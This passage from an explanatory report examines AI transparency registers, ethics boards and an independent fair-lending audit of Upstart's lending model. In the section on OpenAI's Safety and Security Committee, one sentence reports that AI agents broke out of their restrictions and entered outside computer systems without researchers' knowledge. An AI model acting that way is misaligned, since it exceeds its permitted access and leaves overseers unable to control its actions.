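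The British form originally had two tiers. Government Transformation's *Algorithmic transparency promotes public trust around AI* describes the first as a short explanation for the general public of how and why an organisation uses the tool. The second gives the technical specification and more detail on how the organisation makes the decision. The form also covers the data the tool uses, the part humans play, how people can appeal and the risks the organisation has identified. A Dutch entry has similar fields, including fields for the reasons for and against using the algorithm and for impact assessments.

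Independent checks on register records are rare. The Government Digital Service runs support sessions for public bodies and publishes their records, but this does not test whether the records are true. In the Netherlands, the interior ministry set out a plan (Ministerie van BZK, 2025) in which an auditor judges each organisation against a common framework, the organisation's leaders answer to elected representatives for the result, and a national regulator oversees the process. The framework was not yet ready for auditors to use.

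Public registers omit some systems and give incomplete information about others. Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* includes a policy on exemptions, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website about the British scheme, says that transparency has to be balanced against security concerns, including cyber threats. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, the Dutch government raises the same concern as the Swedish agency, that people might game a risk model. That concern is a much stronger reason to withhold a model's exact thresholds than to hide its existence.

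### What an entry tells a garage owner

Vehicles in Great Britain need a regular roadworthiness test, the MOT, and private garages carry out most of these tests. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has a published record for MOT Risk Rating, a tool that helps it spot garages that may not be following the testing rules, so that inspectors can visit them first.

A garage owner who finds the record learns that the rating exists, which agency is responsible for it and what it is for. The purpose matters because a high rating moves a garage up the queue for a visit rather than triggering an automatic fine. From the form's other fields, the owner should also learn what kind of data feeds the rating, where a human is involved and whom to contact.

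The owner cannot learn from the register entry how the garage was rated or whether that rating led to last week's inspection, because an entry describes a tool, not the individual decisions people make with it. It also doesn't show whether the tool flags small garages unfairly often, unless the agency has measured this and published the result. The owner cannot check whether the description is accurate.

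This is still useful because the owner now knows that a rating exists and can ask the agency, a member of parliament or a lawyer a precise question about it.

### Six ways to publish

Governments disagree about what one entry should cover and about who has to write one.

| Scheme | What one entry covers | Who has to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Helsinki, 2020 | One system used by the city | Nobody; the cities volunteered |
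| Dutch national register, 2022 | One algorithm | Nobody by law, though ministries have promised to meet deadlines |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, 2021 | One tool | Central government bodies, under a government policy that took effect in phases from March 2024 |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessments | One automated system that makes or supports official decisions | Federal departments, under a government directive |
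| US federal use-case inventories | One use of AI, in a yearly list | Most federal agencies |
| Australia's AI transparency statements | A whole agency's use of AI | Commonwealth agencies within the policy's scope, since February 2025 |

Unlike the other schemes, Canada's has a department answer a questionnaire before it puts a system into service. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter safeguards at the higher ones, and the department then publishes the result. Because the department needs the score to determine which safeguards apply, the questionnaire is useful even if no member of the public reads it. A British or Dutch organisation can write its entry years after the system went live, when the answers can no longer influence the design.

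Researchers can use the American inventories to see how many AI uses an agency reports and what they are broadly for, but an entry in these long yearly lists is usually less useful to someone with a grievance than a full British record. An Australian statement is even less useful to that person, because it may disclose that an agency uses AI to detect fraud without identifying the system that flagged a particular claim.

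### How much the registers cover

The Dutch national Algorithm Register opened with 109 descriptions and had 1,034 by July 2025 and 1,421 by April 2026. On 5 June 2026, its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450. The register has grown fast, but these counts do not show how many systems are missing from it.

For its 2024 report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or had tried in the previous five years. They named 433, of which only 22 (5%) were in the public register.

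The 5% is a share of all 433 systems, but only 120 of them were in use, while 167 were experiments still under way and 141 had ended. Even if all 22 registered systems were in use, the register would have covered only 18% of working systems. Not every system had to be registered, and the government's deadline for registering the impactful ones was still more than a year away. But coverage may also have been worse than the survey suggests, because the organisations reported on themselves and the auditors did not check their answers. Any system an organisation had lost track of would be missing from both the survey and the register.

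*Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024), by the campaign group Open State, gave a lower figure, estimating that government bodies had published just 2% of their impactful algorithms two years after the register's launch. The register held 675 descriptions at the start of 2025. If Open State counted all of them, it was assuming a total of about 34,000 algorithms, and today's 1,450 descriptions would be roughly 4% of that total. An estimate on that scale could be far off, but it covers more than the Court of Audit's survey, which was limited to AI in central government.

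The entries are also unevenly spread. Amsterdam has 69, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43 and Rotterdam 28, together about one entry in eight. Dordrecht and Maastricht have joined the register but published nothing, and Gouda has not joined. In July 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that more than half of municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered no algorithms. Ministries' progress figures can also omit some bodies. In 2025 Struycken, the state secretary for justice, gave parliament a count that excluded the independent regulators in the ministry's field, which register their systems themselves.

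Britain's register is much smaller. It had 59 records in May 2025 and 125 by April 2026. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* reports 136 records from 73 public bodies, but the page is undated, so the higher count may reflect either later additions or a different counting method.

The British government aimed to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March that year, and it reports that it did. The Government Digital Service overstates the result on its roadmap for digital government, where it says this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The target left out arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent organisations that run many public services, as well as tools that departments adopted after March or failed to identify. Tesseract counted six records from the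 Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the benefits system. Readers cannot tell whether those six are all that the rules require.

In Australia, the dispute is over which agencies must publish AI transparency statements. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, a university centre on automated decision-making, looked for these statements a year after the government made them compulsory. The centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) says they found none for 30 bodies that might be within the policy's scope. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, considers all 30 to be outside it. The researchers wanted the agency to publish an explicit list of the bodies that the policy binds. They also found that very few of the existing statements had the clear, direct link that the agency recommends.

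By June 2026 an independent project had collected 112 Australian statements. If the policy applied to the 30 bodies and they still had no statements, coverage would be about 79%. The agency interprets the rules as excluding those bodies, in which case they do not lower coverage.

### What the entries leave blank

The Dutch central government's audit service examined 37 entries from ten organisations and published its results in October 2026. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), a report for municipal staff, summarises them. Organisations almost always filled in the administrative fields properly. The fields with real content were another matter:

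- Under "considerations", they gave almost nothing but advantages.
- In two-thirds of the entries, the field for impact assessments was empty.
- An outsider could not follow a third of the entries.

The data protection authority found a fundamental rights assessment in only 5% of registered cases, an even lower share than the auditors found. The two results are compatible because the auditors looked for any kind of impact assessment in a small sample of central bodies, while the authority looked for one kind across the whole register.

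An empty field in a register entry may mean that nobody did an assessment, or that somebody did one and left it out. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study of the register's users, found that some knew of privacy assessments that the entries did not mention, which made them doubt the rest. They suggested standard answers such as "not done", "not needed" or "in progress". These would be easy to add and would give an auditor something to check.

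Software from outside suppliers is a larger gap. Five of the ten audited organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register a tool. Municipalities buy much of their software, so this confusion probably explains some of their missing entries.

Entries also change, so someone who wants to challenge a past decision needs to know what the agency was saying about its system at the time. The Australian government's central register publishes no version history. Ben Swift began archiving the country's transparency statements in November 2025, and a program now saves any changes daily. It had recorded 436 changes by June 2026, according to ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*.

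### Who reads them

Before the British government designed its standard, it paid for research into what the public wanted. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes three rounds of online tasks and group discussions with 36 people, 32 of whom stayed to the end. They considered algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing. Hardly any had known that public bodies used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the one that set A-level grades in 2020.

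The participants wanted all the information to be available somewhere, but did not expect to read it themselves unless something went wrong. One said that "you don't read everything but it's important to be there". They expected journalists and researchers to go through it for them. BritainThinks concluded that publication alone was unlikely to have much effect on public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look. Signs, letters or local announcements would do more, particularly where a mistake could do serious harm.

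A sample of 32 people, chosen for variety, cannot show what share of the public holds any of these views. But it is hard to doubt the central finding that people do not browse government databases to check whether an algorithm has affected them. A register that relies on people visiting it will therefore mostly miss those with the most at stake. A decision letter that links to the register entry would reach them.

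The Dutch register can be hard to use. ICTU's researchers held 43 interviews with 50 people in May and June 2023 and watched them use the site. Many needed help to find the page that lists the algorithms. Searching for *parkeer* returned results, but searching for *parkeren*, the Dutch verb for "to park", did not. Interviewees also pointed out that people with a problem usually know the name of the organisation but not that of the algorithm. Still, 27 of the 50 thought that the site worked well. Only four of the interviews were with ordinary citizens, so the study is better evidence about professional readers than about the public.

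It is not yet known whether registers increase trust. The Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the British records improve public understanding and trust. In its public summary, it says the evaluation "provided insights" but gives no results, and it describes the method as an analysis of published records. Such an analysis could show whether the records are clear and complete, but finding out whether they changed anyone's mind would require asking readers. More trust would be a doubtful goal in any case, because an honest entry about a bad system should make people trust that system less.

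Professionals use registers, as the participants in the British research had hoped, often to find out what is missing from them. The Court of Audit compared the Dutch register with its own survey and published the differences. Tesseract combined Britain's separate web pages into a single dataset, so researchers can find out which bodies publish most. Journalists check whether a disputed system has an entry. None of these accounts mentions a court case whose outcome depended on a register entry. A litigant might still use an entry to work out which documents to demand, but there would be little record of that.

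### Do registers leave out the systems that matter?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020). Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the cities had listed a small number of mostly harmless tools and omitted the contested ones. They called this "ethics theater", since a city could then present AI as a routine municipal service while its most intrusive systems stayed out of view.

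Critics are right that organisations that choose what to list have an incentive to favour harmless tools, since listing a fraud model invites a newspaper story and listing a parking tool does not. But registers no longer contain only harmless tools. In June 2025 the Dutch social affairs ministry told the lower house of parliament that the SVB, which pays state pensions and child benefit, had one algorithm in category A and one in category B. Both select people or cases by risk, and the SVB had published both.

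Making publication compulsory is the obvious way to fill gaps in a register, and British experience suggests that it works. Of the 59 records online in May 2025, 53 had appeared in the previous 12 months, after the government began to make the standard compulsory. The other six had appeared in the two and a half years before that. The total then doubled in under a year. When a rule requires records for tools based on their influence over decisions, leaving out a tool that qualifies also becomes a breach.

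The British rule binds only central government, though, and *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages the wider public sector to take part. That wider group includes local councils and police forces, and policing was one of the uses that the public-engagement research asked people about. Each body also makes its own list of tools, so a tool can be left out without anyone noticing if a department overlooks it or decides that its influence on decisions is not "significant". The Dutch categories have a similar weakness. The Court of Audit warned that organisations have an incentive not to classify a system as high-risk, because that classification brings strict legal requirements.

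The Dutch have argued for years about whether to make registration a legal duty. The data protection authority called for one in July 2025. Ministerie van BZK's *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, advised against a legal duty on the grounds that it would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require expensive supervision. In September the minister told parliament that a legal duty was not appropriate for the time being.

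The objection about supervision has some merit, since a duty that nobody enforces would add little. Britain avoided the delay by using a government policy instead of a new law, but a later government can drop a policy more easily. The weak point in the Dutch position is the alternative the ministry was relying on, its framework for the responsible use of algorithms, which it planned to develop into something auditors could use. When the government's audit service examined eight central bodies a year later, six had barely known the framework existed, and the staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex.

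Deadlines that aren't backed by a legal duty have also slipped. National policy was to have every impactful AI system in the register by the end of 2025, but the infrastructure ministry, one of the heaviest users of AI in the Court of Audit's survey, set its own deadline of 2026.

One absence from the register is especially awkward because it again concerns childcare benefits. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits office has used an algorithm called *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare allowance, so that it can offer them help before they fall into debt. More than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. In May 2025 the Court of Audit reported serious flaws, including that colleagues who investigate abuse could read advisers' notes of conversations with parents. On 5 December 2026 Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd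 algoritme* (2026) relayed the newspaper *de Volkskrant*'s findings that the office was still using the algorithm and had not put it in the register. Parents deciding whether to accept the help, and how much to tell the adviser, would have had to learn from an audit report or a newspaper that investigators could read the notes.

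## Ethics committees and oversight boards

Organisations usually write a model card or a register entry after they have decided to build or use a system, whereas an ethics committee is supposed to influence that decision. The committee considers factual questions, such as how often a model is wrong. It also considers questions of value that test results can inform but not settle, such as whether police should score people they have never charged with a crime, or whether a company should sell armed drones for use in schools.

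Some committees have stopped or changed projects. Others collapsed before their first meeting, or the company went ahead without them. Much of the difference comes from the powers and protections the committees start with.

### Design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers the decisions a company faces when setting one up. The paper relies on examples and does not measure results, so it is more useful as a guide to the options than as proof that any of them works. The table sets out the six choices that matter most here and draws largely on this paper.

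| Choice | Organisation keeps control | Committee gains independence |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes members | Management picks them and can drop them | A separate panel picks the first members, who choose their successors; removal needs a special majority and a serious reason |
| Whether review is compulsory | Managers bring the projects they want to discuss | Certain projects cannot proceed without review |
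| What members may see | Briefings that the organisation prepares | Documents on request, direct contact with staff, outside experts |
| Whether advice binds | The organisation may ignore it | A contract obliges the organisation to follow it |
| Whether anyone publishes it | Advice stays private | The public can read the advice and the organisation's response |
| Who pays | The organisation, directly | A trust that the organisation funds years in advance |

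A committee of employees gets information more easily because its members know whom to ask. But senior managers can disband it, and members who oppose a profitable project may suffer for it. Outsiders are harder to pressure, but they depend on what the company shows them. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can delay information or bury the important part in a long document. They advise boards to build relationships with a few trusted employees and to check what management says against other sources, such as internal auditors.

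For its advice to be binding, an ethics board usually has to be a separate legal entity, so that the company can sign a contract with it. The board still cannot force the company to obey, and at worst the company is liable for breach of contract. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, the only ethics board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn decisions about what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for it several years ahead through a trust, and its budget was $20 million a year. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a board that strong, because it would limit their power.

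Lack of time can also limit what a board does. Members of the board at the police supplier Axon, discussed below, had two official meetings a year, for which they received $5,000 each plus another $5,000 a year. A board that meets twice a year can debate whether a product is a good idea but can hardly examine how it works. A company's own safety staff may also check less carefully if they assume the board will catch what they miss.

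An advisory committee still has some influence because its members can publish their objections or resign, and employees may take their side. Such disputes have caused considerable trouble for both Google and Axon.

### Outside advisers at Google and Axon

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later. Eight outside experts were to meet four times that year to consider difficult subjects such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

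One of the eight members of Google's AI ethics council was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had opposed LGBT rights. CBS News' *Google Scraps Controversial AI Ethics Council Days After It Was Announced* reports that nearly 2,400 employees signed a demand for her removal. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, had already turned down his place, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Google then said the council could not function as it had wanted "in the current environment".

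Another member, Bryson, regretted the loss of the council. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she wrote that it was going to spend its whole first meeting looking for weaknesses in Google's draft policy on face recognition, a technology that seemed to disturb the Google staff she had spoken to. Google had told members it wanted people who would be forceful and critical but would also listen.

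Schuett and colleagues conclude that the first appointments can decide whether a board survives, and that a separate panel with enough time and expertise should often make them. A better selection panel might have avoided the dispute over Google's council, though any choice of members would have left out somebody's values. Google could still have ended the council by adding a note to a blog post.

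Axon, which makes Tasers and is the main US supplier of police body cameras, had an outside board that lasted longer and achieved more. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected social media data and to support laws on licence-plate readers. The members were describing their own work, but Axon had publicly accepted the board's position on facial recognition in 2019.

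In spring 2022 Axon's AI ethics board considered a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser, for use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8–4 against the trial. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible trial would need. On 2 June, days after a gunman killed children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, linked to AI-powered surveillance cameras. Members had pleaded with the company to hold back, and they said the announcement bypassed its commitment to consult them. Nine members resigned four days later.

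Axon halted the Taser drone project, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The threat of mass resignation therefore gives a board some influence, but members can carry it out only once. Axon later set up a new council that comments on a limited number of products. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that the company had since bought a maker of military drones.

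Axon has also partly reversed the old board's best-known success. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that check faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, who called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. Barry Friedman, the former chair of the ethics board, wanted Axon to disclose the evaluations behind that claim. The board had objected in 2019 partly because the technology was unreliable, so better accuracy would be a fair reason to reconsider. But unless Axon publishes its results, outsiders have to take its word for the improvement.

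### A police force's committee

In 2019 the elected commissioner who oversees West Midlands Police in England set up a committee to review the force's data projects, the first specialist committee of its kind in British policing. It meets about every three months with the data scientists who build the tools. It may advise the force to approve, change or reject a project, or it may ask for more information. The chief constable decides what to do. The committee has no budget or powers of its own, but it publishes most of its papers and minutes.

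*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to this advice. The researchers interviewed ten committee members, six people from the police force and its data laboratory, and ten community representatives, and read the minutes. Marion Oswald, who led the study, also chairs the committee, and a second researcher is a member. Colleagues without ties to the committee analysed the interviews with committee members and police, but the favourable findings still warrant a little caution.

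The police shelved a project called Most Serious Violence, which was meant to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years, partly because of the committee's objections. A police interviewee recalled the committee saying repeatedly that a "fifty four percent prediction" about a named person was not good enough. The project also had a coding error, and the true figure was much lower. A competent audit should have found the error, but even if the code had been sound, somebody would still have had to decide whether a 54% prediction justified sending officers to a person's home.

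The committee also influenced a tool that estimates which known offenders are likely to commit seriously harmful crimes. Members worried about records of searches in which officers had found nothing, since these partly reflect whom officers choose to stop. The laboratory removed those records, and a police interviewee said this did not make the model less accurate. Members also asked whether the remaining data could indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity. The laboratory tested this and reported that it could not.

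A third dispute was still under discussion in mid-2024. In 2022 the laboratory had recommended, in its own evaluation, adding data about people whom police had recorded as suspects but had not charged. It argued that officers already used this information and that it could help them prevent crime. Some committee members thought that adding the data conflicted with the presumption of innocence and could greatly increase the number of people flagged as high risk. A test could measure how much the extra data improved predictions, but not whether the improvement justified treating uncharged people this way.

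Interviewees disagreed about how much power the committee had. One police representative could not recall ignoring any of its recommendations. Another complained that finished tools were going unused because staff were waiting for permission, even though the committee was only supposed to advise. One committee member could not tell whether the work was making a real difference or was "tick-box compliance". Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because no public document consistently records whether the police followed the advice on each project. Adding a column for this to the published minutes would take little effort.

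The committee also knew too little about what happened after its reviews. Members complained that they often could not find out how officers would use a tool, and there was no clear rule about when a system in use should be reviewed again. The offender tool shows why such a rule is needed. Its precision, the share of people it flagged who went on to commit serious harm, fell sharply after the initial tests, until the laboratory rebuilt the model in 2022. A committee that approved the tool on the early figures would have overestimated its precision in use.

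The committee has since changed its name. The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes the panel's advice on a chatbot for non-emergency calls. Callers now learn that they are not talking to a person, and they can bypass the chatbot to reach one. The panel wrote this report about its own work, but the changes are specific enough for anyone to check by phoning the force.

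### Review that researchers cannot skip

The West Midlands committee relies on the police to take its advice seriously, whereas researchers must complete Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review before they can receive a grant from a participating programme. Applicants must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines then responds, and may ask for more work.

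This approach is attractive largely because the researchers have not yet started and can easily change the plan. Axon, by contrast, had already invested in its drone idea when the board voted.

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who created the scheme, reported on its first year with an AI grant programme in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Of the researchers who answered their survey, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey was small, so the margin of error on the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, potential misuse, and unrepresentative data. The survey results are encouraging for a new procedure, but they are the opinions of people who had just received grants through it. The study did not compare their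 projects with similar ones that had skipped the review, or track whether they did less harm.

Hospitals and universities have used research ethics boards for decades, and in the United States most federally funded research on people cannot begin until one has approved it. The boards read the study plan, judge whether the risks are reasonable, and check that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. They can require changes or refuse approval, which gives them more power than almost any AI committee.

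There is little evidence about how well these boards protect people. Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of research on American boards found 43 studies. Most examined how the boards were organised, how long they took to decide and how consistent their decisions were, and the studies revealed little about whether participants were safer. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still recommending that regulators examine ways to measure the boards' effectiveness.

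The question is hard to study because serious injuries in research are fairly rare and, since review is compulsory, researchers have no obvious group of unreviewed studies for comparison. Some of the benefit may also go unseen, because scientists who expect a refusal will not propose a dangerous study. The lack of evidence therefore does not mean that the boards fail. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI ethics board could review model releases in a similar way, while considering a wider range of possible harms. That may be a good idea, but the evidence from medical review boards cannot show that it would work.

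### Bodies with formal power at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a power that outside advisers lack. It consists of members of the company's board and has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, as Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the committee.

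Paul Christiano, who helped develop one of the main methods for training language models from human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. At the time, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), OpenAI was facing renewed scrutiny because AI agents had broken out of their restrictions and entered outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but warned that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable, and he asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment should not reassure people until the committee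 has done something that outsiders can see.

Members of such a committee can stop a release only for reasons they know about, so they depend on what employees tell them. Schuett and colleagues list protecting whistleblowers as one job an ethics board could do, and note that this works only if employees trust the board. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's norms as they understood them. This is only their side, but if they are right that staff are afraid, the committee may hear about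 problems too late to use its veto.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, sits outside the company's board and holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees select their own successors. They hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke was joining them. Kahn (2026) reported the appointment of the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October. This arrangement is close to the independent appointment that Schuett and colleagues recommend, and it gives the trust more legal force than any ethics board in their paper, except perhaps Meta's.

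Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). This lets them elect the three directors the trust does not choose, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The same article reports that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees. The trust can therefore be sure of filling only three of the seven seats with its own choices, one short of a majority.

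In October 2026 one of the four board seats that the trust fills was empty, which left its appointees with three of the six filled seats and without a majority. The chief executive could break a tied vote under the rules in force before the share offering, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops. loops presumes that some large majority of shareholders can dissolve the trust, but outsiders could not check the conditions because the agreement that governs it was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also calls the trust opaque, though it reports that the trust can stop company decisions as well as choose directors.

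Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission against profit. This gives them some protection if investors sue over a decision to put safety first, but does not require such a decision.

Formal power can also fail when a board uses it. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Whether or not they were right about Altman, they had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last. No public dispute has yet tested whether Anthropic's trustees could do better, and they now face shareholders who can sell whenever they dislike a decision.

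### Ethics washing and questions of value

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical principles or committees that serve mainly as public relations. An organisation benefits from its advisers' reputations while retaining all decision-making power, and may tell lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary because experts already provide oversight. Critics made a similar complaint about "ethics theater" in the city AI registers.

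The charge has plenty of support. Google publicised its council before it had done any work, and ended it as soon as it became embarrassing. Axon followed its board's advice on several products, then bypassed it on one the chief executive cared about. Companies also tend to avoid giving boards the binding powers that would make their advice hard to ignore.

Some ethics committees appear to have influenced what organisations do, beyond providing good publicity. Axon kept facial recognition out of its cameras for about six years, and West Midlands Police gave up data it wanted to use. A committee deserves more credit when outsiders can identify something the organisation wanted and gave up. By that test, the West Midlands committee has a better public record than some more prestigious bodies, even though it has no formal powers. Its records are incomplete, however, so the full extent of its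 influence is hard to judge.

Committees also do work that an auditor cannot, such as choosing the criteria for an audit. An auditor could have applied the Swedish benefits agency's own fairness thresholds correctly and found nothing wrong with its fraud model. A committee that included people who claim benefits, and that met before anyone had seen the results, could have asked how many false accusations were acceptable and who should bear them. It might still have chosen badly, but it would have had less reason than the agency to choose thresholds that the model could pass.

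That argument depends on who sits on the committee. Community representatives in the West Midlands told Oswald and colleagues that they were unsure what the committee was for, and some feared that their lack of technical knowledge would leave them exposed in meetings. Committee members replied that they wanted people's experience of policing, not technical expertise. Until more community representatives join, academics and officials will mostly be guessing what the public would accept.

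Even a well-chosen committee has little right to settle these questions for everyone. The members who resigned from Axon's board called on legislators to regulate police technology, and Friedman later said neither police forces nor vendors should decide on facial recognition by themselves. On this view, a committee may contribute most by telling the public about a disputed product early enough for elected representatives to act.

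That requires governments to act, and Australia's has recently abandoned two plans to do so. Johnson (2026), in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, reports that the government dropped plans for ten mandatory AI guardrails in 2025. It also scrapped an expert advisory body on AI a few months after announcing it, having spent almost A$200,000 looking for members.

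## How an independent AI audit is carried out

An auditor's job is to find out how much unfairness or risk a particular system produces, while an ethics committee can debate how much is acceptable. The auditor agrees what to examine and for whom, chooses criteria, obtains access, gathers evidence and runs tests. The organisation then has a chance to correct mistakes before the auditor writes an opinion. Later, the auditor checks how the organisation responded.

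Few audits are public enough for outsiders to follow all these steps. One exception is the audit of Upstart, an American company whose machine-learning model helps banks decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. The model uses information about applicants' education as well as their finances. In February 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded that people from historically Black colleges and colleges serving many Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this. The two sides and a civil rights organisation, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, then appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent auditor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2024) describes the whole episode.

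### Scope and criteria

The parties began with a contract, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020). The auditor, Relman Colfax, was to find out whether Upstart's model disadvantaged any group that US lending law protects and, if it did, whether another model could predict as well while doing less harm. The audit did not cover Upstart's marketing or its handling of existing loans, and Relman Colfax drew no conclusion about whether Upstart had broken the law. The audit is therefore not proof that the company treats borrowers well in general.

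The campaigners would see the full audit reports in confidence. They needed them because they had promised not to sue Upstart for lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. The public would get a summary. Upstart paid for the audit, up to $1.75 million, and the fee could not depend on the conclusions.

Relman Colfax took its criteria from disparate impact law, under which a lender can be liable without intending to discriminate. The criteria are whether the model disadvantages a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need equally well.

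To answer the first question, the auditor counted a gap in approvals only if it was unlikely to be due to chance and the group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's. For example, if Upstart approved 50% of white applicants and 43% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 86%, which would fail this test but pass the 80% rule of thumb that US employment regulators developed. The contract required the auditor to show the parties its methods before running the tests, so that neither side could choose a measure to suit the results.

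### Access, evidence and tests

Upstart had to provide the data and documents that the tests required. It could withhold source code and other technical secrets unless the auditor judged them necessary. This limit matters because a company that decides what an auditor needs can control what the auditor finds. In return, the auditor promised to keep the data confidential and not to trade in Upstart's shares.

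The main evidence came from outcomes for real applicants in 2021 and early 2022. Relman Colfax had to estimate which groups applicants belonged to, and it left out Native Americans and multiracial people because the estimates for them were too unreliable. It included only people who would have qualified for a loan from at least one partner bank if the model approved them, to avoid attributing the effects of a bank's own rules to the model. The evidence for early 2022 is weaker because Relman Colfax relied on ratios Upstart had reported and did not repeat its full analysis.

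*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the firm's third report, gives the results. The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 90% in every period. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above the threshold, and no gap in interest rates was large enough to count.

The auditor separately tested for proxies, which are inputs that help the model predict repayment mainly because they reveal an applicant's race, sex or age. Some inputs could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but it found no evidence that this was the main reason they helped predict repayment.

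Relman Colfax then searched for a fairer model by varying the existing model's settings and combinations of inputs. An alternative qualified only if it remained accurate enough and did not create a significant new gap for another group. The search produced a model that would probably have narrowed the gap for Black applicants.

### Corrections, opinion and follow-up

The parties had two weeks to comment in writing on each draft, then up to 30 days to resolve disagreements, though Relman Colfax had the final say. Their comments could cover the methods, the findings and whether a recommendation was commercially reasonable. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) would let the company point out only factual errors and omissions that materially affect the report. This narrower rule seems safer, since a company could use a month of discussion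 to get the findings softened.

The contract also required the parties to avoid any suggestion of legal liability as far as reasonably possible, and it barred the public reports from including Upstart's specific test results. Readers therefore know that the ratio for Black applicants was below 90%, but not whether it was 89% or 60%.

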